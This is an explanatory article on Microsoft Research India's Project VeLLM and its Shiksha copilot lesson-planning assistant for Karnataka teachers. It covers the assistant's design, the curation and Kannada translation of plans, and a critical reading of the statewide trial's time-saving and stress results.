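# Tanuja Ganu, Project VeLLM and the deployment of language-model assistants in India

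## Why Project VeLLM began and what its first school pilots showed, 2023 to 2024

Project VeLLM (short for "uniVersal Empowerment with LLMs") was a research project at Microsoft Research India, the company's laboratory in Bengaluru. It aimed to make large language models useful to people who would otherwise be left out because of their language, income or poor internet connection. A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers requests in ordinary language; ChatGPT, released in November 2022, runs on one. The project's first product, and the one with the fullest public record, was Shiksha copilot (*shiksha* is Sanskrit for "instruction"), an assistant that drafts lesson plans for teachers in government schools. Tanuja Ganu, an engineer and research manager at the laboratory, helped build it.

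A copilot is an LLM-based assistant that drafts work for a person who stays responsible for it. For example, a teacher asks for a lesson on the circulatory system, gets a draft and decides what to keep. An LLM on its own bases that draft on its training data, which may have little to do with the syllabus in Karnataka, the southern state where the pilots took place. Developers therefore use grounding, which ties the model's output to a chosen source, in this case the state textbooks. The software finds the relevant textbook passages and adds them to the teacher's request before the model starts to write, so the draft relies less on the training data.

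### Ganu's career and her view of field validation

Ganu holds a master's degree in computer science from the Indian Institute of Science, where she specialised in machine learning. According to her current Microsoft Research biography, she began her career in energy. At IBM Research in India she co-invented nPlug, a system for managing electricity demand. She then co-founded DataGlen Technologies, which monitors renewable power installations, and was its chief technology officer. At Microsoft she led a centre called Societal Impact through Cloud and Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), which tests research ideas with outside partners.

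In a podcast interview, Microsoft Research's *Evaluating and validating research that aspires to societal impact* (2020), Ganu explained how SCAI chose its projects. A project had to address a serious, widespread problem and offer a research challenge. It also needed a credible partner who knew the field, a plan for rigorously evaluating its impact, and a route to what she called graduation within two or three years. Graduation could mean becoming an independent organisation, as a tuberculosis project did when it became the company Everwell, or releasing open-source software that others could build on. Ganu had no fixed measures of success. She asked whether a technology "can support the people and ecosystem" and help solve the problem, and she accepted that a deployment might equally invalidate the researchers' hypothesis. She described these criteria three years before the first school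 pilot, so they are a fair standard for judging the pilots.

Ganu was one of VeLLM's leading members, but it is unclear from the sources how far she led the project. Microsoft Research's project page lists seven people, with Ganu first and her colleague Akshay Nambi second, and names no leader. In an earlier Microsoft Research biography, Ganu wrote that she led SCAI, but only that her research included "the work on" VeLLM and Shiksha copilot. She also co-wrote the project's main evaluation of language models and the later study of Shiksha copilot.

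### The language gap of 2023

The project's page, Microsoft Research's *Project VeLLM* (2023), sets out five research problems that stood between LLMs and most of the world's population:

1. Multilingual language models: measuring and improving how well LLMs work outside English.
2. Responsible AI and safety across languages and cultures, which includes defining and reducing bias in languages other than English.
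3. Multimodal models, which handle images, speech and video as well as text.
4. Knowledge representation and grounding. Much of what a school or a farm needs to know sits in printed books and videos, and software has to extract it before a model can use it.
5. Cost and optimisation, because an assistant for people with little money has to be cheap to run.

The team's data on the first problem came from *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023), which tested several LLMs on 16 datasets covering 70 languages. In one test, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing would score about a third. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 76.2% in English and 49.1% in Urdu. When the researchers machine-translated the Urdu into English first, the score rose only to 54%.

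There was also a price gap. LLMs process text in fragments called tokens, and commercial providers charge by the token. OpenAI's models at the time split an average word of Tamil or Malayalam into about ten tokens, which made requests in those languages substantially more expensive. All these figures describe models from 2023, and GPT-4 had already narrowed the gap in the same tests, but they explain why a laboratory in Bengaluru treated language as the first obstacle.

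VeLLM was also meant to be a platform. In *Shiksha copilot*, a proposal for a conference talk, Ganu (2023) described the goal as a common base for "population-scale copilots" in education, farming and health care, all of which have to cope with many languages, cheap devices and weak connections. Microsoft also had commercial reasons for the project. In the *Fortune* article *India’s population speaks over 100 languages*, Gordon (2024) reports that Kalika Bali, a principal researcher on the project, told him she hoped people who gained access to technology this way would eventually use Microsoft products, among others.

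### The classroom problem

The project started with lesson plans, which state what pupils should learn, how the teacher will teach it and how to check that they have learned it. Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shiksha Copilot* that school administrators and education authorities require written plans as proof that a teacher has prepared and is following the curriculum. Karnataka's education department also prescribes the 5E format, whose phases are Engage, Explore, Explain, Elaborate and Evaluate. Three critical needs emerged from focus groups that the project's partner organisation held with 29 teachers: compliance with the 5E format, alignment with the state curriculum and help for classrooms with few materials.

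Teachers do this work for several subjects and grades, and many do it in two languages, English and Kannada, the main language of the state. Parimala H. V., who teaches science to grades 6 to 8 in Bengaluru, spent an hour or more a day preparing for each class and often worked until midnight. Large classes add to the load. In an early 2024 feature, Microsoft cited UNESCO data for 2020 showing 33 pupils per teacher in Indian primary schools, against a world average of 23, and the figure can be far higher in city classrooms. One pilot school in the same feature had five teachers for 69 pupils but lacked equipment, and its science teacher also taught mathematics.

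### From ten schools to thirty teachers

Nambi, a principal researcher who had worked with Ganu on other projects, recalled on Microsoft Research's podcast series *Ideas* being sceptical of ChatGPT when it came out but curious whether it could speed up work on practical problems. Education became the test case. In early 2023 the laboratory approached the Sikshana Foundation, a Bengaluru non-profit that designs low-cost programmes for government schools and works with 50,000 of them in six states. Its chief executive, Prasanna Vadayar, had already looked for a way to relieve teachers of preparation work but had given up until better technology came along.

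A first pilot was running in more than ten schools in and around Bengaluru by 30 October 2023, when Nambi and Ganu described the project on the Microsoft Research blog. Some teachers were doubtful at first. Mahalakshmi A., who teaches science at a rural school outside the city, could see how digital tools helped pupils but not how they would help her. She changed her mind during a two-hour workshop in which she made several plans she could use.

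At the end of December the pilot had 30 teachers in 30 schools, 25 of them rural. A teacher chose the class, subject, language and topic from menus, set the length of the lesson, and received a plan with activities, videos and questions. Each teacher generated three or four plans a week on average. In a lesson on the circulatory system, Mahalakshmi's pupils took their own pulses and compared the results, as the copilot had suggested. It had also suggested a blood-typing laboratory, which was not possible at her school.

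Accounts of this stage differ slightly on which languages were used. Microsoft described a test in English and Kannada in which only six of the 30 teachers taught in English, while The Christian Science Monitor's *How AI helps to bridge learning gaps in Indian schools* describes an English-language bot, with regional languages to be added later. Sikshana planned to reach 100 schools by March 2024, but the expansion probably fell short, since in June 2024 Ganu spoke of a completed pilot with 50 teachers.

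What the public heard about was the time saved. The claims from this period look alike until one sets them next to each other:

| Who reported it | Whose experience | Before | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nambi and Ganu, on the Microsoft Research blog | One teacher, Parimala | 60–90 minutes | 60–90 seconds |
| Ravindra K. Nagaiah, a teacher, to Microsoft | His own | Up to 40 minutes | Within 10 minutes |
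| Sikshana's survey of December 2023, in Microsoft's feature | The "vast majority" of the 30 pilot teachers | An hour or more | 5–15 minutes |
| Smitha Venkatesh of Sikshana, to The Christian Science Monitor | Teachers in general | No figure | Up to 75% less time |
| Nambi, in the Microsoft Research podcast | Teachers in general | About 60 minutes | 5 minutes |

The top row differs from the others. Its sixty to ninety seconds is plausible as the time the software needs to produce a draft, but it cannot include much reading, let alone the changes teachers then made. Ravindra, for example, asked for a different activity when he lacked the materials, or for a shorter video. If a one-minute draft needs twenty minutes of correction, it saves about forty minutes out of an hour, not fifty-nine. The survey comes closer to measuring the time until a teacher has a usable plan, which is what matters.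 Venkatesh's 75% matches the slow end of the survey's range, an hour cut to fifteen minutes.

The survey is weak evidence because Sikshana was asking the 30 users of its own pilot for estimates. Nine in ten said that the plans needed minor modifications at most, which could mean that the plans were good or that busy teachers did not check them closely. The weakest figure, which comes from one teacher, Parimala, has spread the most widely. NCERT, the national council for school education, quotes her in a set of training slides and lists plans "in under two minutes" as a general outcome of the tool, citing Microsoft's blog post. The later statewide trial produced firmer numbers by surveying teachers before and after they used the assistant.

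The pilots had a credible partner and addressed a real problem, but they did not yet have the rigorous evaluation of impact that Ganu's 2020 standard also required. They showed that teachers wanted the tool and could fit it into their week, but did not establish whether pupils learned more.

### Safeguards and the worry about data

Ganu described the copilot's safeguards in the October 2023 blog post. The team had designed and tested its prompts (the standing instructions sent to the model with each request) at length, and had added content filters and moderation. It had also tested the system with red-team assessments, in which testers look for harmful behaviour, and simulated jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's rules. She said these measures were meant to ensure that the copilot "consistently produces factual and trustworthy content."

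That is a statement of purpose, and she gave no error rates. It also conflates two kinds of failure, inappropriate content and factual error. According to Microsoft, the filters and built-in prompts kept out inappropriate material, for instance on race or caste, but such filters will pass a polite, well-written mistake about chemistry. Microsoft's own feature article contains one. It opens with a class using hibiscus juice as an indicator, an idea from the copilot, and says the juice turns green with lemon and pink with baking soda, when the real colours are the other way round. It is impossible to tell whether the mistake arose in the plan, the classroom or the write-up, but only grounding or an attentive teacher would catch an error of this kind.

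Ganu's answer to this was to begin with teachers instead of pupils, which she called a conscious decision in *Panel*, a Microsoft Research Forum discussion with O'Neill and other colleagues in June 2024. The teacher is the "expert in the loop", who can check and override what the model produces, and pupils have no direct contact with it. She also argued for involving underserved users in the design from the start and for collecting feedback at every stage of a deployment. She wanted lessons to include local detail, so a lesson on a balanced diet in Karnataka ought to mention ragi mudde, a finger millet dish. Her position is consistent with what she had said in 2020. However, it depends on teachers having time to check the model's output, and the copilot was created because they had so little time.

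Critics at the time worried more about data than about errors. Prateek Waghre, executive director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, said nobody could tell what data AI tools in Indian schools were collecting, how anyone would use it, or whether pupils and parents could refuse. He was speaking to the Thomson Reuters Foundation, whose report ran in The Christian Science Monitor. India had a data protection law, but Waghre did not know how the authorities would enforce it and doubted that it would cover AI sold as part of public digital infrastructure. Human Rights Watch and others had already reported leaks of data on millions of pupils and teachers from Diksha, a government education app that was not part of the Microsoft project despite its similar name. The government had not commented on those reports, and the ministries for education and information technology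 did not respond to the journalists' questions.

Waghre was speaking about AI in schools generally. Shiksha copilot was a milder case than the facial recognition systems that some Indian schools use for attendance, because teachers used it and pupils did not. But Diksha had leaked teachers' data as well as pupils'.

### The state launch of October 2024

On 18 October 2024 Madhu Bangarappa, Karnataka's minister for school education, launched the assistant as a state programme in Bengaluru. His department signed a memorandum of understanding with Sikshana and Microsoft Research India to carry it out. According to Deccan Herald, the first phase would cover four subjects and train 1,000 teachers from 750 schools, across every educational district in the state, with more teachers and subjects to follow. Bangarappa said that Rahul Gandhi, a national leader of his party, had written to urge the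 use of AI in schools, and that the state's chief minister had then told him to act.

In The Hindu's *Karnataka launches AI-powered digital assistant for teachers* (2024), the minister promised that the training would raise "the teaching ability of teachers and the learning ability of children", but the pilots had not measured children's learning ability. The state was also getting a somewhat different tool from the one the first 30 teachers had tried. Those teachers had generated each plan from scratch. Sikshana had since decided to collect and edit the best plans in advance, so that most teachers would start with one that someone had already checked.

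## How lesson plans were generated, translated and checked for the statewide trial

For the statewide trial, which began in December 2024, educators whom Dennison and colleagues call curators checked the lesson plans. They first corrected the learning objectives, which list what pupils should know or be able to do after the lesson. They then corrected the English plan that the model wrote from those objectives, and finally the Kannada translation. A plan had to pass these checks before it entered the database from which teachers took their copies. However, a minority of teachers, called power users, could also generate new plans that no curator had seen.

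### From the textbook to an English draft

The team began with the state textbooks for science, mathematics, social science and English in grades 5 to 10. Software turned each page into an image, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, extracted the table of contents. Two optical character recognition (OCR) programs then converted the images into text and divided it by chapter.

The software cut this text into chunks of 512 tokens, roughly 400 English words each. An embedding model turned each chunk into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so a computer can match "light bouncing off a mirror" with "reflection at a polished surface" even though the two phrases share hardly any words. The team stored the embeddings in a search index, arranged by chapter.

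Shiksha copilot grounds its lesson plans through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which depends on this index. For each lesson, the software finds the chunks closest in meaning to the request and passes them to GPT-4o. The model still writes every sentence and can misstate a fact that is correct in the textbook.

The system uses several components, which the developers call agents. One retrieves the passages, and another writes the plan phase by phase so that later activities can build on earlier ones. A third writes test questions using Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills that starts with recalling facts. The prompts specify activities that a school with few materials can manage. A validation agent checks that the output is complete and correctly formatted, and can have the system generate it again, but its listed tasks do not include checking facts.

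Karnataka's 5E format gives the plan its structure. It comes from constructivism, the view that pupils learn by building up ideas themselves, which is why they investigate a topic before the teacher explains it formally. A grade 10 science plan on the reflection of light shows what goes into each phase:

| Phase | Purpose | In the Reflection of Light plan |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Arouse curiosity and connect the topic to what pupils know | How do mirrors work? Could you signal for help with one? |
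| Explore | Let pupils investigate | Pupils tilt a flat mirror and look at themselves in both sides of a spoon |
| Explain | Put the ideas into words and formalise them | The laws of reflection, and the images that flat, concave and convex mirrors form |
| Elaborate | Apply the ideas in new settings | Temple pools, car mirrors in Bengaluru, and a group activity |
| Evaluate | Assess what pupils have learned | Multiple-choice and written questions at three levels |

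### Correcting the objectives first

Sikshana's teaching specialists selected 23 curators, a mix of experienced teachers and student educators. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject. Fifteen worked on plans for classes taught in English and eight on plans for classes taught in Kannada.

The English-medium curators found that the objectives GPT-4o drafted were often superficial. For Reflection of Light, it produced three: understand the concept of reflection, explain its laws, and describe how light behaves at polished surfaces such as mirrors. A class could meet all three without learning what kind of image a mirror forms, or that mirrors come in different shapes. A curator replaced them with seven objectives, including ones on the image in a flat mirror, the difference between concave and convex mirrors, the images each forms, and what people use them for.

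GPT-4o then wrote the plan from the corrected list of objectives, and the Explain phase has a passage on nearly every one. RAG alone would not have ensured this, because even when it retrieves the right pages, the objectives determine which parts of them the lesson covers.

### The English review

The curators' software divided each English plan into content blocks, such as an activity or a set of questions, and curators rated and edited each block separately. Of the 7,744 blocks they reviewed, about eight per plan, they rated 96.13% suitable for classroom use, 3.53% in need of minor adjustments and 0.34% unusable. The unusable blocks, about 26, typically broke off early or contained a system error message, and had to be regenerated. The automatic check was not fully reliable either, since a validation agent ought to catch faults like these.

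Curators edited 314 blocks, or 4.1% of the total. Of these edits, 70.7% were to formatting, such as line breaks, bold type and punctuation. In the other 92 blocks, or 1.2%, curators changed the content. The answer options in multiple-choice questions were often wrong, and mathematics curators also found the same answer listed twice. They took particular care with these questions because pupils would see them directly.

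Dennison and colleagues take the low edit rate as a sign that the English content was generally reliable. The content probably was good, but the rate overstates how well the model did because it excludes a subject specialist's work on the objectives, which had already guided the plans. One curator, who had handled 42 plans, said that "an expert teacher is definitely required" for the objectives, whereas an ordinary teacher could spot the few mistakes in the plans themselves.

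The edit rate also depends heavily on who reviewed the plan. Only one curator reviewed each plan, and curators' edit rates ranged from 0% to 16.67%, with an average of 4.87%. Differences between curators accounted for almost four times as much of the variation as differences between subjects. Ratings also varied by curator, and at least one curator gave every block the same rating. A curator who changed nothing may have received excellent plans or may have skimmed them. If all the curators had edited at the rate of the strictest one, they would have changed about 1,290 blocks instead of 314.

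Many edits to English-language lessons were matters of taste, so the strictest curator was not necessarily the most accurate. Two curators would have had to review the same plans independently to show how many errors one curator misses.

There is direct evidence that curators missed some. The finished Reflection of Light plan, which the researchers published as a sample of curated work, still contains several mistakes in physics:

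- It places the angles of incidence and reflection in the same plane as the mirror's surface. They lie in a plane at right angles to it.
- It gives shaving mirrors as a use of real images. The enlarged face in a shaving mirror is a virtual image; a real one would be upside down.
- One multiple-choice question asks which option is not a use of convex mirrors, and two of the four options are correct.
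- It suggests that fishermen signal with a concave mirror, which would focus sunlight into a narrow beam. Such a mirror brings sunlight to a point close by, after which the light spreads out again. A flat mirror would work better.

The plan's two group activities could also hurt pupils' eyes, but neither activity's description includes a warning. In one, pupils bounce a laser pointer's beam between mirrors, and in the other they may use concave mirrors to focus sunlight on a target.

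These mistakes concern the lesson's central topic, and the faulty question is the kind of error that curators were looking for, although one plan is not enough to estimate an error rate. Curation was meant to spare teachers the job of finding errors, but Microsoft tells educators in the project's public code repository to validate all content before they use it in class. The errors in the sample plan suggest that teachers should follow this advice.

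### Translation into Kannada

The team trained a separate, smaller model to translate the finished English plans. General translation systems handle technical terms in such text poorly because they are trained on little scientific or educational writing, and they do even worse in Indian languages with little training data (Joglekar and Umesh, 2024, in *Shiksha*, an unrelated project despite the name).

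The starting point was Sarvam-1, an LLM with two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from the Indian company Sarvam AI. It covers ten Indian languages, including Kannada. According to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 1*, the model needs 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word in these languages, while earlier multilingual models often needed four to eight.

The developers adapted Sarvam-1 with Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which specialises an existing model using less computation than full retraining. An LLM stores its parameters in large tables called matrices, and full retraining would adjust every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so the adapted model uses W + BA. Training changes only B and A. For example, a W with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns holds four million numbers. If B is 2,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 2,000,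 together they hold 64,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many.

The team built the training examples by matching sentences from the English and Kannada editions of the textbooks and having an LLM write more sentences around a glossary of school terms. It added human translations of general text from IndicTrans2, an open translation project, and sample lesson plans that local teachers had put together.

In spite of this preparation, the Kannada curators had to rework almost everything:

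| | English plans | Kannada plans |
|---|---|---|
| Plans analysed | 965 | 26 |
| Content blocks edited | 4.1% | 94.4% |
| Share of edits that were formatting only | 70.7% | 2.5% |
| Subject with the fewest edits | Social science, 0.82% | Social science, 88.9% |
| Subject with the most edits | English, 6.16% | Mathematics, 99.0% |

A block counts as edited if a single word changes, so the Kannada figure does not mean that 94.4% of the text was wrong. English-medium curators looked for errors in content and teaching method, while Kannada-medium curators concentrated on grammar, terminology and style. The Kannada sample is also small. These factors do not come close to explaining a gap of ninety percentage points. The curators found the structure of the lessons largely sound but the language poor.

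Many corrections replaced a literal equivalent with the term that Kannada textbooks use:

- For "symmetry", the translation had *samarūpate*, which means uniformity. Curators changed it to *samamiti*.
- For "barter system", it had *vinimaya paddhati*, which could be any system of exchange. The precise term is *vastuvinimaya paddhati*, an exchange of goods.
- For India's freedom struggle, it had *svātantrya hōrāṭa*, or "freedom fight". The textbooks call it *svātantrya saṅgrāma*.

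In each case the translator used a word with roughly the right meaning, but not the one pupils will meet in their books and examinations. Mathematics has many terms that hardly occur in everyday Kannada, which probably explains why it needed the most editing. RAG did not help at this stage because it had supplied textbook passages for the English draft, and the translator worked from the finished English plan.

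Sentence structure was another problem. Kannada normally puts the verb at the end and places descriptions before the thing they describe, so a translation that follows a long English sentence too closely soon becomes hard to understand. The translations also contained English words within Kannada phrases, as in *oxygen cakra* for the oxygen cycle.

### Translating plans or writing them in Kannada

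Dennison and colleagues accept that writing in English first was a practical choice, but argue that it risks carrying the assumptions of English into Kannada lessons, which they see as a deeper problem than poor wording. They believe each language has its own ways of knowing that translation alone does not capture. They also stress that the poor Kannada output is due to the limits of the models, since people who know Kannada well can write technical material in it.

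The researchers propose that teachers and other local experts write content directly in Kannada, with digital tools for sharing it. This material could later help train better Kannada models. They also want teachers to be able to correct errors, with each correction reaching every later user. Teachers already exchange materials in their professional networks, and the researchers would use these networks to supplement expert review.

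The review does not test whether lesson plans written originally in Kannada would be better than translated ones, though the idea is plausible. The curators corrected grammar and vocabulary but did not report that the lessons reflected an English way of thinking. A fairer test would compare translated plans with plans teachers wrote from the Kannada textbook.

Sharing teachers' corrections would address the terminology problem more directly. Once one teacher has replaced *samarūpate* with *samamiti*, no other teacher should have to make the same change. But a wrong correction would spread just as easily, and the English review showed how much even selected curators differ. There might also be few corrections to share, because teachers in the trial seldom saved their changes in the tool.

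### Kannada models in 2026

GPT-4o and Sarvam-1 are 2024 models, and translation of long documents has improved since. On 4 September 2026 Bodhan AI, a centre for AI in education at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, worked with the research lab AI4Bharat to release four open models for Indian languages, covering translation, OCR, speech recognition and speech generation. The Week's *New multi lingual AI stack from IIT Madras aims to personalise education* (2026) reports that Bodhan AI wants developers and government institutions to build educational software on them.

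The translation model can take a whole document at once and preserve its headings, lists and tables, which makes it well suited to lesson plans. Bodhan AI's *Indic Translate*, the technical description of the model, reports that an AI judge gave the model's Kannada sentences 4.96 out of 5 for meaning and 4.88 for fluency. Whole documents are harder to translate, and one passed only if it scored at least 75 out of 100 and kept both its meaning and its formatting. Across all 22 languages tested, 62.7% passed according to one AI judge and 38.2% according to another. For Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Translate*, a later product from the company behind Sarvam-1, the figures were 29.9% and 16.1%. The model's pass rate was more than double Sarvam Translate's with both judges, though the judges disagreed widely about how good the translations were.

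The gain is much less clear for single sentences. On chrF++, which measures how closely a translation matches a human reference, the new model scores 51.1 from English into Kannada, and IndicTrans2, released in 2023, scores 51.0. The measure can penalise a good translation that uses different words, so human judgements matter more. So far, evaluators have judged only the model's previous release, which they compared with Sarvam Translate on 100 Kannada sentences. They rated both translations good in 38 cases and both poor in 17.

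The new release may well do better, but AI judges can also miss faults that speakers notice. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) describes a similar problem with Kannada, Hindi and Telugu written in Latin letters, where native speakers disagreed with the automatic scores. That study had only one speaker per language, and the lesson plans use Kannada script, so it is only a reason for caution.

Terminology also remains a problem. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), which presents a test of factual knowledge in Indian languages, reports that Google's translation tools handled terms from law and political science inconsistently. The researchers switched to an OpenAI model to translate the test into 19 languages, including Kannada.

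Better OCR could help with the other route, generating plans directly from Kannada textbooks. Sankrityayan (2026) reports in *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech* that the centre's OCR model reads 86.2% of printed words correctly on an internal test covering 22 Indian languages and English. At that rate about one word in seven is wrong, so someone would need to proofread the extracted text before it could be used to generate plans.

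A current translation model would probably leave Kannada curators less to correct than they had in 2024, but still some. Bodhan AI advises users to allow more time for reviewing translations from English than translations into English. It also warns that the model mixes Kannada and Latin numerals in Kannada text, so curators would have to correct the numerals in every mathematics plan.

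## What happened when 1,043 teachers used the assistant, December 2024 to March 2025

The statewide trial reached 1,043 teachers in 757 government schools, slightly more of both than Karnataka had announced at the launch. Teachers who answered surveys before and after the trial reported feeling less stressed and spending about two hours less a week on lesson planning. Dennison and colleagues had no comparison group, so it is uncertain how much of the change came from the assistant. Five of the nine authors, including Ganu, work at Microsoft Research, which built the assistant.

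### How the trial worked

Government officials helped the Sikshana Foundation recruit teachers of grades 5 to 10 from 35 educational districts. Every school taught in Kannada, and some also had English-medium classes. Four Sikshana mentors ran the three-hour training sessions, in person or online. Each mentor then supported about 250 teachers through a WhatsApp group, phone calls and school visits. Sikshana paid for the curators, the deployment and the AI usage with philanthropic grants.

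The researchers analysed the platform's usage logs and interviewed 43 people: 22 teachers, 17 curators and the four mentors. They also surveyed teachers before the training and again three months after deployment. They received 601 complete responses to the first survey and 406 to the second, and compared those 406 teachers' answers across the two surveys.

All teachers began as standard users. Sikshana later gave 146 of them, or 14%, wider access as power users:

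| | Standard users | Power users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teachers | 897 | 146 |
| Copy a curated plan and edit it by hand | Yes | Yes |
| Generate question papers with AI (final month only) | Yes | Yes |
| Have AI edit a plan or write a new one | No | Yes |
| Ask about a particular lesson in Lesson Chat | No | Yes |
| Ask for general teaching help in Edu Chat | No | Yes |

Sikshana chose the power users for their activity on the platform and upgraded them in stages. It wanted structured feedback on the AI features and hoped to build enthusiasm. It also had to pay for each use of the model, so it wanted to see how much teachers used these features before offering them more widely.

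This was a cautious way to release features whose output no curator had reviewed, but it limits what the trial can show about them. Power users were keen before they got the chatbots, so any difference between them and standard users could come from the teachers themselves rather than the chatbots.

### Light use and few recorded edits

Most teachers (87.6%) used the assistant on a smartphone. Many had no computer, and some said they could now plan on the way to work instead of at home in the evening.

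Use was light. Of the teachers who made plans, 60.8% were active on only one day and made an average of 2.62 plans each. The rest were typically active on three days and averaged 9.8 plans, though one teacher made 159. In total, teachers made about 5,540 plans from the curated ones, or roughly five each over the trial.

Many teachers said in interviews that they could not find time on school days and preferred to plan the whole term in one sitting. Two or three plans can cover many class periods, since one English teacher said that a single lesson takes 10 to 15. But the survey respondents taught between two and three grades each on average, so 2.62 plans would seldom have covered a term's work. Some of the single-day users may have tried the assistant once and stopped.

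Teachers made 1,480 of their plans from Kannada versions and the rest from English ones, which Kannada-medium teachers also used when there was no translation. If the 26 Kannada and 965 English plans in the curation review were all the plans available, teachers copied each Kannada plan about 57 times on average and each English plan about four times. A mistake missed by a Kannada curator could therefore reach many more classrooms than one missed by an English curator.

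Teachers saved changes to only 85 plans, or 1.53%. Dennison and colleagues argue that this does not show blind acceptance, because teachers told them that they adapted plans in their heads, using ideas from training courses, colleagues and WhatsApp groups, and had no time to type the changes in. Experienced teachers relied heavily on this mental planning, while newer ones kept closer to the written text.

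This explanation is plausible, especially for people working on a phone, but it rests on what 22 teachers said about their own habits. The researchers did not observe lessons. Teachers can also adapt a plan without checking it. A teacher who replaces a treasure hunt with a relay race has used professional judgement but may still repeat the plan's mistake about the laws of reflection. Researchers could test how well teachers check by giving them plans with known errors and counting how many they correct.

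Teachers in similar schools elsewhere find it hard to check AI output. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, about general-purpose chatbots. Checking took time and subject knowledge, and government schools supported teachers less with it than private schools did. Most of the 13 accepted AI help with lesson plans, but none accepted learning objectives drafted by AI. Karnataka's curators had also found the objectives to be the weak point. The curators' work spared teachers in the trial some of this checking, but only for the curated plans.

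### Paperwork as the reason to use it

Before the trial, teachers usually spent 45 to 90 minutes on each written plan they had to submit to the authorities. Colleagues shared their plans, but these were rarely in the required 5E format, so teachers had to rewrite them, often by hand. With Shiksha copilot, most teachers finished a plan in under 15 minutes.

The assistant produced a detailed plan for teaching and a short table for the official file, with the teacher's name on it. Teachers liked having their names there because it helped them show the authorities that the plan was their own work. Some authorities accepted a printout. Others still required handwriting, so teachers at their schools copied from the screen. That rule predates AI, and those authorities kept it because they believed writing a plan out made teachers engage with it.

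Dennison and colleagues describe relief from this paperwork as a main reason teachers adopted the assistant. A mathematics teacher with 17 years' experience complained that "all the time goes into writing lesson plans", which left none for preparing the class. The English teacher who spoke of 10 to 15 periods said teachers submit the same plans every year just for the record.

So a plan on the platform was not necessarily taught in a classroom. Teachers did use some of the material, and in the second survey they reported trying about six of the suggested activities on average. But some of the time the assistant saved was time teachers had spent on a document that they said had little to do with their teaching. The education department could save them some of that time by asking for shorter plans.

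The assistant did not help with teachers' other paperwork, such as entering pupils' details for APAAR, a government student ID scheme. Such work often cut into lessons.

### How much time the assistant saved

The 406 teachers reported spending an average of 2.02 fewer hours a week on lesson planning than before. The changes varied from teacher to teacher, with a standard deviation of 4.1 hours. Dividing the average change by the standard deviation gives the effect size, which the researchers report as d = -0.494 (negative because time fell) and class as small to medium. If the changes followed a bell curve, about three teachers in ten would have reported no saving or an increase.

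A 95% confidence interval shows how far the average might be off through chance alone:

2.02 ± 1.96 × (4.1 ÷ √406) = 2.02 ± 0.40

That gives a range of roughly 1.6 to 2.4 hours. A drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance in which teachers answered. But the range does not account for faulty memory, differences between teachers who answered and those who did not, or anything else that changed between the two surveys.

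The respondents were 39% of the teachers in the trial, and heavier users were more likely to respond. Power users made up 14% of all teachers but 23.9% of respondents, so about two thirds of them completed both surveys, compared with about one third of standard users. Teachers active on several days were also over-represented, making up 49.1% of respondents but 39.2% of users.

Adjusting for how active teachers were changes the estimate of time saved only slightly. The more active teachers reported saving 2.64 hours a week and the less active 1.50, so weighting each group by its share of all users gives an average of about 1.95 hours. This assumes that teachers who did not answer saved as much time as equally active teachers who did. If those who did not answer saved nothing, the average across all 1,043 teachers would be about 0.8 hours.

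The logs cast more doubt on the figure. The less active group is apparently the same as the single-day users, and the saving they reported is too large for the number of plans they made:

| | Active on one day | Active on several days |
|---|---|---|
| Plans made per teacher | 2.62 | 9.8 |
| Reported saving per week | 1.50 hours | 2.64 hours |
| Reported saving over a ten-week term | 15 hours | 26 hours |
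| Saving if each plan had spared a full 90 minutes | 3.9 hours | 14.7 hours |

Even on that generous assumption, the plans account for about a quarter of the reported saving in the first group and a little over half in the second. The plan counts cover all users, and survey respondents may have made more plans than the average user. They may also have used colleagues' plans, or spent less time searching for activities and test questions.

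Other explanations have nothing to do with the assistant. The second survey came near the end of the school year, when teachers may have had fewer new lessons to plan. In both surveys, they estimated their weekly hours over the previous two months from memory. They received the survey through WhatsApp groups run by the mentors who had trained them, so some may have wanted to give the answer they thought was wanted, although the researchers promised confidentiality.

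On a seven-point scale, teachers' reported stress from teaching demands fell by 0.72 points on average, and the median fell from 4.25 to 3.25. Teachers active on several days reported an average drop of 0.85. Those active on only one day reported a drop of 0.60, which is a large drop to attribute to one day's use.

A comparison group would have helped to separate these explanations. Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, randomly assigned 68 schools in England either to use ChatGPT for planning Year 7 and 8 science lessons or to avoid generative AI, so any end-of-term lull would have affected both groups. Teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on this planning and the others spent 81.5, a saving of 25.3 minutes. A panel that did not know how teachers had made the materials found no evidence of a difference in quality.

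The English saving is much smaller than Karnataka's two hours, but it covers only part of each teacher's timetable, and those teachers were not using a tool designed to complete official paperwork. The more useful lesson is to have teachers keep weekly diaries, which rely less on memory. Researchers did this in a later trial of Aila, an AI lesson planner, described in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend planning lessons?*

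Sikshana could have made a fair comparison with little extra work. It trained teachers in phases anyway, so it could have chosen at random who went first and surveyed the others while they waited. I expect such a comparison would show that the assistant saves time, since it cuts an hour of copying to fifteen minutes, but probably less than two hours a week. The team is now testing the assistant with about 30,000 teachers in neighbouring Telangana, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Cornell study finds AI lesson planner saved teachers time* (2026), so the size of the saving matters more.

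### What teachers liked and what was missing

Teachers rated 87% of English plans and 81% of Kannada plans "very good", but curators had already corrected these plans. Curators had changed nearly every block of the Kannada plans, so the Kannada ratings reflect their work at least as much as the model's. The answer options also raised the ratings, because the alternatives were "needs some improvement" and "does not meet requirements", with no option for a plan that was merely adequate.

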